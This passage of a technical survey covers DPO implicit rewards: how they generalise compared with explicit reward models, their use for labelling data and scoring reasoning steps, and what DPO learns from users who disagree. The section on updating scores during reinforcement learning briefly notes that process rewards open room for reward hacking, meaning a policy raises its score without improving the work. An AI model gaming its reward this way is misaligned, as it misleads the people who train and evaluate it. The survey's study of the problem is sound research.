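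Similarity to a preferred answer raises the implicit reward when the coefficient is positive, as it does with an explicit reward model, but lowers it when the coefficient is negative. Coefficients are likely to be negative when two different tokens are interchangeable, as synonyms often are. Training can therefore lower an answer's reward because it paraphrases the preferred answer.

Freezing the hidden states exaggerates the problem. The earlier example of likelihood displacement did the opposite. It fixed the token vectors and let the hidden state change, so a word could gain probability because its vector resembled another word's. Real training changes both, so an implicit reward can learn something about words that weren't in the training answers. We need experiments to measure how much, because the analysis can't show it.

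### A theorem about words that training never used

Razin and colleagues prove that under some conditions an implicit reward learns nothing at all about unseen words. They assume that:

- the hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only $u$ in the explicit model and the token vectors in the policy
- every answer in the training data is a single token
- each kind of reward model is capable of ranking every training pair correctly.

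Both models learn by gradient descent with a sufficiently small step size, and the reference model is the policy as it was before training.

Under these conditions, both models eventually rank all the training pairs correctly and their losses approach zero. But on pairs of single-token answers that never appeared as answers in training, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training, however good the hidden representations are.

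The proof follows the "sure" and "nope" example. The loss has no gradient for the vector of a token that never appears as an answer, so training never changes that vector. Two such tokens start with equal implicit rewards, and any later change in the total affects both equally. Their rewards therefore stay tied, and Razin and colleagues count a tie as half right.

The explicit model can do better because it learns a direction among the representations. Gradient descent turns $u$ towards the shortest vector that separates each preferred training answer from its rejected answer by at least 1:

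$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \langle u, h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \rangle \ge 1 \text{ for every training pair}$$

After enough training, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. This guarantees good results only if the representations are well organised. If the language model represented "sure" as closer to "no" than to "yes", the explicit reward could rank it wrongly.

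The theorem covers unseen answers but not unseen prompts. Razin and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to unseen prompts if the possible answers stay the same. A DPO model trained to judge statements with "yes" or "no" might therefore judge new statements well but have learned nothing about "sure" or "nope".

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

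The first test on language models used prompts asking whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four answers expressing agreement and four expressing disagreement, and always marked agreement as preferred. They trained implicit and explicit reward models on 80 prompts, using four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. This time they trained all the parameters, and the answers were short sentences.

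Razin and colleagues found that implicit and explicit reward models both ranked the original answers perfectly, on both training and new prompts. When the researchers reworded the answers, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 1, but the implicit models' accuracy fell to 0.022 on the training prompts and 0.019 on new ones. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference.

An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, while the theorem predicts a tie. The wording probably contributed. Two of the four disagreeing answers in training began "My judgement", and the reworded agreeing answers all began "My response would be". Training had made "My" less likely as a first word, which would also lower the reward of the reworded answers, whatever came next. This dependence on particular words is still harmful, and the explicit models trained on the same sentences did not make the mistake.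 But other paraphrases might have given results closer to one half.

The next tests used ordinary preference data and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, then tested them on 200 unseen pairs. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the answers in those 200 pairs or translate them into French or Spanish, which changed nearly all the words but kept the meaning. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and judged 39 to be accurate. To test a change of subject, they used pairs about mathematics and code.

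They repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. They then tested the reward models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which cover the same subject in different words, and on its chat and code pairs, which cover new subjects.

| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
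| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen RewardMATH pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the wording changed but the subject didn't, though they also lost nearly 9 points of accuracy on the paraphrased and translated answers. After training on chat, the implicit rewards were about 10 points more accurate than the explicit models on mathematics and code. Both kinds were close to chance on chat and code after training on mathematics.

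The explicit models may owe the largest gap, 98.8% to 51.5%, to recognising a style of solution rather than checking the mathematics. In those RewardBench pairs, the preferred solution is a reference answer written by a person, and the rejected one was written by a language model. Lambert and colleagues warn that the format of the reasoning questions may contain misleading cues. Even if the explicit models relied on style, the result would still show that they generalise better than the implicit reward to whatever distinguishes those answers.

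On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found no overall difference between implicit and explicit reward models, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points after training on UltraFeedback. Razin and colleagues argue that unseen pairs from the same dataset are a mild change of wording, since they have similar content but different words. This may have mattered less in the earlier study because Lin and colleagues trained on about 100,000 UltraFeedback examples, fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues, and many fewer of the words in their test answers would have been new.

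The implicit reward's advantage on mathematics and code is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma 2B on RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover the same two subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%, the reverse of Razin and colleagues' result. After training on Chatbot Arena, the explicit reward scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. Across all three training datasets, implicit rewards scored between 65% and 74%, and explicit rewards between 62% and 83%. Explicit rewards may need more or better-suited data to transfer to a new subject, but neither group varied the amount of data to test this.

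### Ruling out other causes

Another difference is that the explicit reward uses only the representation of the finished answer, while the implicit reward also depends on the states at every earlier token, which might be misleading because they don't reflect the whole answer. But when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the representations of all the tokens, the gap between the two kinds of reward remained. It also remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward during training and testing. This doesn't conflict with Lambert and colleagues' finding that the reference model is essential, because their DPO models had been trained with one.

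A third kind of reward model supports the explanation more directly. It shows the language model a question and an answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Like an implicit reward, this comes from the model's next-token probabilities, but the model reads the answer before scoring it, as an explicit reward model does. Razin and colleagues found that these models ranked the reworded agreeing and disagreeing answers perfectly, and did better than implicit rewards when the words changed in the larger tests. The problem therefore comes from scoring an answer by the probability of writing those exact words, rather than from using token probabilities in general.

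### Writing correct answers and recognising them

Before this work, a common explanation for the gap was that an explicit reward model only has to check answers. A DPO model's reward comes from its probabilities, so it would seem to need to learn to write correct answers too, which is often harder. Lin and colleagues mention this conjecture without testing it.

Razin and colleagues argue that this view is mistaken because the implicit reward measures how much more likely an answer has become, not how likely it is. If we multiply the reference model's probability for every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, every correct answer has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

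For example, suppose the reference model writes a correct answer once in a million attempts, and β and δ are both 0.1. The new policy ranks every pair correctly but writes a correct answer fewer than three times in a million. If the reference model's chance of success falls faster than any inverse polynomial as the problem gets longer, the new policy's chance does too, even though it ranks every pair correctly.

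The argument shows that such a policy exists, but not that a neural network can represent it or that training will find it. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes along the edges of a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no one knows an efficient method for finding a cycle in every network. Ten points can be listed in about 3.6 million orders. If a network of ten points has only one such cycle, 20 of those orders describe it, since the route can start at any point and go in either direction.

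The researchers generated networks of ten points and, for each one, paired a valid cycle with an ordering of the points that was not a valid cycle. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 pairs and tested it on 200 new ones. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the new pairs correctly, and the explicit reward ranked 98.0% correctly. But when asked to write a cycle for each network, the DPO model produced no valid cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

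This is strong evidence that a policy's implicit reward can judge answers well even if the policy isn't good at writing them. However, the task may suit token-by-token scoring. Every rejected answer lists all ten points, so its only possible fault is that two neighbouring points in the list have no edge between them. The policy can penalise this at a single step by giving the next point a lower probability. An argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from its earlier steps might be much harder to judge this way.

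Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap between the answers that DPO and RLHF policies write to the difficulty of writing good answers. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may affect how well those policies perform, but they object to using it to explain why implicit rewards rank answers written by others less accurately than explicit reward models do. They add that reliance on particular words could be another reason DPO policies do worse than RLHF policies.

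### The size of the reward gap

Even if implicit and explicit reward models ranked answers equally well, they might not be equally useful for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* showed that reinforcement learning can be slow when a reward model gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues therefore also measured the average absolute difference between the two scores in each pair. They divided it by the standard deviation of each model's rewards on the test set, since otherwise a model could have a larger difference just because its rewards were on a larger scale.

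| Training data | Test | Explicit margin | Implicit margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| UltraFeedback | Changed wording | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| UltraFeedback | New subjects | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs | 1.60 | 1.38 |
| RewardMATH | Changed wording | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| RewardMATH | New subjects | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The explicit models had larger margins in every case, including on unseen RewardMATH pairs, where both kinds of reward were 97% accurate. A benchmark that reported only accuracy would rate them equal on those pairs, although reinforcement learning might progress faster with the explicit one.

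A large margin helps only when the ranking is right. On mathematics and code after chat training, the explicit models had larger margins but were less accurate, so a policy might also learn their mistakes faster. These margins were measured on test-set answers, but the speed of training depends on how much the reward varies over the policy's own answers, which the experiment didn't measure.

Lambert and colleagues said in 2024 that they didn't know whether a high RewardBench score would lead to better results in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* checked its benchmark against the results of RLHF, and Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with performance in later uses. They also note that better ways of evaluating reward models haven't brought matching improvements in the models people train with them, and that simpler methods such as DPO reportedly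 work better in many cases. A DPO model can therefore be a good choice for writing answers even when a separate reward model would be better at ranking them.

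## Using implicit rewards to label data and score reasoning steps

A developer who has trained a model with DPO already has an implicit reward and can use it instead of training a separate reward model. Researchers have used these rewards to label new answers, select the most useful preference pairs and score individual steps of a solution.

### Labelling a model's own answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start with a DPO model and train it further on its own answers. They call the method DICE. Each round has four steps:

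1. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. The implicit reward scores them, with the current model as the policy and the model it was trained from as the reference.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one in a new pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.
4. DPO trains the current model on the new pairs, using the current model as the reference.

No person or outside model judges the new answers, so it isn't obvious why the model should improve. In the ideal case, the loop only weakens the KL penalty. The first DPO policy, $\pi_0$, is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. If the next round fits the same reward perfectly with the same β, it multiplies by $\exp(r/\beta)$ again:

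$$\pi_1 \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp(r/\beta) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(2r/\beta)$$

One round of DPO with half the β would have given the same policy. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, ordinary DPO raises the best answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.53. A first round of self-labelling would raise it to 0.80, and a second to 0.93.

Real training differs from this because the implicit reward is imperfect and the loop always marks the top-scoring answer as preferred, however small its lead. The new pairs also consist of answers the current model writes, which the original dataset may not cover. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on these answers is one of the main sources of improvement.

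They made two changes to the basic loop. The implicit reward favoured long answers so strongly that the preferred answer in a new pair was on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected one, so they subtracted a penalty for each character, set to bring the average length difference close to zero. They also mixed in pairs from the original preference data, in case the model reinforced its own mistakes.

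The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results after two rounds. This benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers with reference answers. The win rates are adjusted for answer length.

| Method | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original DPO model | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| More DPO on the original data | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Model prompted to grade its own answers | 14.1% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

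On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions, DICE raised the Llama model's score from 22.3 to 39.1. The gain is useful confirmation because the researchers had chosen β for each method using its AlpacaEval 2 results.

Much of the gain depended on the length penalty. One round on Zephyr without the penalty or the original data raised the win rate only from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding the penalty raised it to 18.9%, but doubling the penalty lowered it to 14.4% and made the answers much shorter. The implicit reward was therefore useful for labelling only after the researchers corrected its known length bias. Even then, they saw no further improvement after three rounds.

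Lin and colleagues ran a similar loop with both kinds of reward. They trained the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, then labelled its answers to a different set of prompts. One run used the DPO model's implicit reward and the other used an explicit reward model trained on the same UltraFeedback data. The figures are length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval:

| Reward used for labelling | After plain DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
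|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The explicit reward model produced a gain of 3.8 points over two rounds, compared with 1.0 for the implicit reward. In both cases, most of the gain came in the first round.

The uncorrected version of DICE gained only 0.6 points in its first round, close to the 0.9 that Lin and colleagues found, so DICE's gains of 8 to 9 points conflict with their result less than they seem to. DICE also took its prompts from UltraFeedback, which its starting models had already trained on, while Lin and colleagues used new prompts. Their accuracy tests showed that a change of prompts tends to hurt the implicit reward more.

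Chen and colleagues did find a case where the implicit reward labelled data better. They took 500 pairs of answers written by Zephyr and compared each reward's choices with GPT-4o's. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and another trained on 555,000 pairs agreed 65.6%. A DPO model may therefore be a relatively good judge of its own answers. But they did not train a policy with either explicit model's labels, so Lin and colleagues' experiment is a more direct test of which reward is better for labelling data. A comparison with the length penalty applied to both rewards would be more informative than either experiment.

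### Choosing which pairs to train on

An implicit reward can also help select training pairs when a labelled dataset is too large to use in full. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, subtract the rejected answer's implicit reward from the preferred answer's and keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest result. They calculate these differences using a released DPO model, based on Llama 3 8B, and its reference model, then train a different model on the selected pairs.

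The argument for selecting pairs with small implicit reward gaps is that the DPO gradient gives little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. But this weight depends on the gap in the model being trained, which is zero for every pair at the start of training. The selection method uses another model's gaps as a rough guide to which pairs will stay difficult.

Qi and colleagues describe the selected pairs as borderline cases, which may be misleading. They rank gaps by signed value, so a gap of −5 comes before a gap of 0. If the selecting model ranks 75% of a dataset's pairs correctly, the other 25% have negative gaps, and the 10% with the most negative gaps are all pairs that the model ranks opposite to the label by a wide margin. Some of these pairs may usefully correct the model, and others may be mislabelled.

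The researchers tested the method on four datasets. They trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | Reward model, chosen 10% | Random 10% | All data | DPO, chosen 10% | Random 10% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
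| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The chosen pairs beat a random sample every time, but for DPO the advantage was only about one point. Training on a random 10% had already raised the win rate from 2.6% to between 16.6% and 19.6%, so most of the saving comes from DPO not needing all the data.

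Reward models trained on the full dataset scored higher overall in three of the four cases and did better on reasoning questions in all four. The difference was large on Skywork, where accuracy on reasoning was 83.5% with the full dataset, 61.4% with the chosen pairs and 63.4% with the random ones. A developer who needs a reward model for mathematics or code should check what this selection method removes before relying on it.

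The method saves training time but requires extra computation to select the data, because two models must each process both answers in every pair. The selection may also reflect the selecting model's biases.

DICE builds pairs with the largest reward gaps, while Qi and colleagues look for pairs with the smallest. These choices are compatible because DICE uses the implicit reward to create the labels, which are more trustworthy when the gap is large, whereas Qi and colleagues already have labels and want to find the ones a model has yet to learn.

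### What the score of one token means

The log ratio of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so we can score part of an answer by adding up only some of the terms:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. This is only arithmetic, so a token with a high score did not necessarily make the answer better.

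Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give the terms a meaning by treating each token as a separate decision. Let $s_t$ be the prompt and the tokens written so far. Its value, $V^*(s_t)$, is the reward the best policy can expect from there on, minus the KL penalty it will pay. For the best policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

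If the whole reward arrives at the end, $r(s_t,y_t)$ is zero for every earlier token, and a token's score is the amount by which it changes the value, called an advantage in reinforcement learning. When the scores are summed, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the answer's reward minus $V^*$ at the prompt. This $V^*$ equals the $\beta \log Z(x)$ in the original derivation.

We can see this in the earlier example, where a correct ending earns 2 and a wrong one earns 0. With β at 1, the value is 1.91 after the good opening, from which the reference model usually ends correctly, and 0.49 after the poor opening. If the reference model chooses each opening half the time, the value at the prompt is 1.43.

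| Opening | Ending | Opening's score | Ending's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Correct | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.48 | −1.91 | −1.43 |
| Poor | Correct | −0.94 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Poor | Wrong | −0.94 | −0.49 | −1.43 |

A correct ending gets little credit after a good opening, because the reference model was likely to produce it anyway, and a lot after a poor one. Because the scores depend on how the reference model usually continues, they measure progress rather than whether a step is correct in itself.

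Rafailov and colleagues prove that token scores of this form can represent any preferences that follow a token-level version of the Bradley–Terry model. But the scores don't recover which token originally received the reward, because a reward given at the third token and one given at the end can produce the same comparisons between whole answers.

There is little evidence that DPO learns sensible token scores from human preferences. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on comparisons of Reddit summaries, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry-level to management. The token scores changed mainly at the two errors. This and a few similar examples are encouraging, but they don't show how often the scores are wrong.

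The same paper shows that, for an ideal DPO policy, searching for high-reward answers is equivalent to searching for the most probable ones. Beam search approximates this by keeping several partial answers at once. Keeping five improved the win rate by 10 to 15% over keeping one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, so the wider search seems to have exploited errors in the reward.

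### Step scores from right and wrong answers

In mathematics, developers want to know where a solution went wrong. An outcome reward model scores only the finished solution, while a process reward model scores each step. Step labels are expensive. One automatic method, Math-Shepherd, estimates a step's quality by having a model finish the solution several times from that point. A ten-step solution with eight attempts per step needs 80 continuations.

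Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this by training a log ratio on finished solutions and then reading off the scores of the steps. Their justification is an identity. For a partial answer $s$, which includes the prompt,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\Big[\exp\big(\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

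where both probabilities on the left cover only the tokens written after the prompt, and $\hat r_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward of the completed answer. To see why it holds, replace $\exp(\hat r_\theta/\beta)$ by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. When we average over the reference model's continuations, its probabilities for them cancel. The trained model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1, which leaves only the ratio for $s$.

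The partial score is a kind of average of the final scores the reference model could reach from that point. With a large β it approaches the ordinary average, and with a small β it approaches the best possible score. But the identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the partial scores agree with the model's own final scores, which may be wrong.

Yuan and colleagues therefore had to test the scores. They took 33,000 mathematics problems, had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write eight solutions to each, and checked the solutions against the known answers. They trained the DPO version on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They trained another version with cross-entropy, an ordinary classification loss, to predict from the log ratio whether each solution was correct, so it needed no pairs.

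They then used the scores for best-of-N sampling with 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each problem in a standard test set. Each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. Without selection, the three models that wrote the solutions averaged 39.1% accuracy.

| Method of selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability under untrained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, trained on the same problems | 47.8% |
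| Implicit reward, cross-entropy version | 48.4% |
| Best released process reward models | 49.1% |
| Implicit reward, DPO version | 50.4% |

The DPO version did best, although Llama's own probabilities, before any reward training, gave more than half of its gain over no selection. Data collection and training for Math-Shepherd used about 39 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Scoring with the implicit reward takes more computation than with an ordinary process reward model, because it runs two models. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, writing and scoring together took 41% longer. With a 70-billion-parameter writer, they took only 10% longer. Yuan and colleagues also found that leaving out the reference model when scoring did not reduce accuracy, whereas it did in Lambert and colleagues' tests of chat models.

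Models that were good at scoring solutions were often poor at writing them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solved 45.2% of the problems before reward training and 25.8% after reward training with DPO. A version trained with a loss called KTO solved 46.6% but was the worst of the implicit rewards at choosing solutions. This supports Razin and colleagues' argument that a model can judge answers through a log ratio without being able to write them.

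These results show that a log ratio can hold useful information about reasoning, but not that ordinary DPO on human preferences would produce one that does. The labels here record whether an answer is correct, so the standard is the same for everyone, and the score of a partial solution can reflect its chance of leading to a correct answer. Comparisons of chat answers may also reward length or tone, so a token that commits the model to a longer answer could get a high score without improving the answer.

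### Updating the scores during reinforcement learning

A process reward model can be more useful during training than afterwards, because the policy can learn which parts of a solution helped. It also gives the policy more opportunities for reward hacking, or raising the score without improving the work. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains a model to score steps without step or outcome labels, identifies reward hacking as a main difficulty in using such models for reinforcement learning.

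Cui and colleagues (2025) address the problem in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* with PRIME, a method that updates the reward model as the policy changes. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. The implicit reward model then trains on those same solutions with cross-entropy, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. PRIME combines the reward model's token scores with the correctness of the final answer, and compares each solution with the others for the same problem.

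Updating the reward model this way needs no step labels, so the updates can continue throughout training. The reward model starts as a copy of the policy after supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't need a separate stage of reward training.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, PRIME improved average results on reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the supervised model. The final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven benchmarks with a tenth as much training data. According to Hugging Face's *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME* page, PRIME used 230,000 supervised examples, while Qwen used 2.5 million. Qwen also used 618,000 examples to train a reward model, and PRIME used no separate data for this.

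The 15.1% compares the final model with one that had no reinforcement learning, so it includes whatever the policy learned from the correctness of its final answers as well as the contribution of the implicit reward.

### Correct totals with misleading steps

Training on whole answers can leave the scores of individual steps almost undetermined. In the example with openings and endings, suppose the data contains only the good opening with a correct ending and the poor opening with a wrong one. A policy could fit this data by raising the probability of the good opening from 50% to 88% and leaving the endings unchanged. Both answers would get the right totals, 0.57 and −1.43, but every ending would score 0, including a wrong ending after a good opening, whose true score is −1.91.

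If training determined the total score for every possible answer, it would also determine each token's score exactly, because a probability distribution over whole answers fixes the probability of each next token. But real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a DPO reward with the cross-entropy version from Yuan and colleagues on ProcessBench, which asks a model to locate errors in step-by-step solutions. With the small Qwen3-0.6B model, the DPO reward scored 27.8 and the cross-entropy version scored 25.4 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

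Their alternative keeps the log ratio but trains it at every token in a solution. It divides the score so far by the number of tokens and trains the result to predict whether the solution will end correctly. A correct solution can still contain unsound steps, but over many solutions the model can learn which beginnings tend to succeed. The credit for a step is the change in score from its start to its end.

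| Test | DPO | Cross-entropy on whole solutions | Training at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating errors | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Choosing among finished solutions | 25.1% | 26.3% | 28.1% |

The new method uses the same kind of right-or-wrong labels, so training on totals had left some of the labels' information about steps unused. The new method improved at locating errors much more than at choosing finished solutions, so best-of-N results like those of Yuan and colleagues are weak evidence that the individual step scores are right.

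Better step scores also helped in reinforcement learning. Policies trained with the new reward averaged 16.3% on reasoning problems, compared with 14.0% for those trained with the DPO reward. Gao and colleagues then updated the probabilities of other likely tokens as well as the ones the policy had written, which raised the average to 16.7%. This extra update brought only limited gains when the implicit rewards were unreliable, because it also spreads their errors to tokens the policy had not written.

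## Long, short or medium summaries: what one policy learns from users who disagree

Two people can want different summaries and both label correctly, whereas a wrong solution to a mathematics problem is wrong for everybody. Shirali and colleagues use a small example to show what DPO learns from the comparisons of users who disagree. The policy can write a short, medium or long summary, and the population is split equally among three types of user. Type A users strongly favour long summaries, type B users strongly favour short ones, and type C users slightly prefer medium ones.

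| User type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward, but DPO ranks it first.

### Why the medium summary wins

We can see the cause by working out how often each type chooses the medium summary over the long one:

| User type | Reward gap (medium minus long) | Chance of choosing medium |
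|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 4.7% |
| B | 1 | 73.1% |
| C | 1 | 73.1% |
| Average | −0.33 | 50.3% |

As in the earlier example about boiling an egg, the pooled figure averages the types' probabilities, not their reward gaps. If everyone had the average gap of −0.33, the medium summary would win only 41.7% of the time. Type A's gap is three times as large as the others', but it moves the probability only about twice as far from 50%, by 45 percentage points instead of 23. The two types that mildly prefer medium therefore just outweigh the one that strongly prefers long.

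By symmetry, the medium summary also beats the short one 50.3% of the time, and the short and long summaries each beat the other half the time. DPO can fit all three figures exactly by giving the medium summary a reward about 0.013 higher than the other two, since ln(0.5032/0.4968) is about 0.013.

Making type A's preference stronger has almost no further effect. If type A valued long summaries at 1,000 instead of 4, medium summaries would still win 48.7% of comparisons with long ones. Weaker preferences would remove the problem. If every reward were divided by ten, medium would win 49.2% of the time and DPO would rank it last, as the average does. The logistic curve is nearly straight close to zero, so averaging before or after applying it gives almost the same result there.

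Even a reward gap of 0.013 can change the policy substantially if β is small. Suppose the reference model writes each length equally often. At β = 0.1, DPO's best policy writes medium summaries 36% of the time, while the policy that is best for the average reward writes them 1.8% of the time. At β = 0.01, the figures are 64% and practically zero.

The problem can't be detected from the data either. In the egg example, no single set of rewards could match the pooled choices, but here one set matches them perfectly. A population in which everybody had rewards of 0, 0.013 and 0 would produce the same percentages, and the medium summary really would be the best for those people.

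Shirali and colleagues also trained policies in a simulation with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle. There were three equally common user types, whose favourite answers were 10 places apart. The average reward was higher for answers near the two outer favourites, but DPO favoured the ones in the middle.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat disagreement between users as one case of hidden context, their term for any information that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. A labeller's identity, the instructions she followed and her mood that day are all hidden context if the dataset leaves them out.

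Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves the majority a little reading but may leave poorer students without information they need to afford college.

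Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to such data ranks answers by their Borda count. Write $D$ for the distribution from which the dataset's alternatives come. The Borda count of an answer is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $P$ is the preference of the whole population. The medium summary has a Borda count of 0.502 if all three lengths are equally common in the data, and the other two have 0.499.

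Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, a small change in any answer's reward brings no improvement, which requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big] = B(y)$$

for every answer. The fitted rewards must therefore predict each answer's overall win rate correctly, although they may get individual match-ups wrong. The left side rises with $\hat r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

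Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did. Shirali and colleagues' result for DPO follows the same way, with the implicit reward in place of $\hat r$. IPO gives the same ranking.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward that can give every answer any score. Halpern and colleagues describe what can happen without the second assumption. Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model restricted to a linear function of fixed features can rank one answer above another that every labeller prefers. The cause is the same as in Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example.

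If people always choose the answer they prefer, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in their individual rankings. A person's top answer therefore counts the same whether she adores it or finds it only marginally better than the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equalled its number. From 0.8 upwards, it was twice the number half the time and zero the other half, depending on a hidden variable. Average utility therefore equals the number throughout, and option 1 is the best. But option 1 has a Borda count of only 0.55, the same as option 0.45, because it loses to nearly everything whenever its utility is zero. Ordinary preference learning produced utilities that closely followed the Borda count.

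Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count and the average rank answers identically when people's deviations from the average reward are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer, provided that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. In the summary example, the distributions differ, because everyone gives the medium summary a reward of 1, while rewards for the long one range from 0 to 4. We should therefore expect the two rankings to differ mainly where some answers divide people much more than others do.

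The link to voting also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. In the summaries example, type A users choose long over medium 95% of the time and long over short 98% of the time. If they always chose long and nobody else changed their choices, the long summary would have the highest Borda count.

### The answers that happen to be in the dataset

Because the Borda count measures an answer against whatever else is in the data, it can change when nobody's preferences do. Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally common user types and three answers:

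| User type | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second answer has the highest average reward and narrowly beats the first in direct comparisons, 50.2% to 49.8%. But the first beats the third 57.5% of the time, while the second does so only 52.0% of the time. The more often the third answer appears, the more the first's overall win rate rises relative to the second's.

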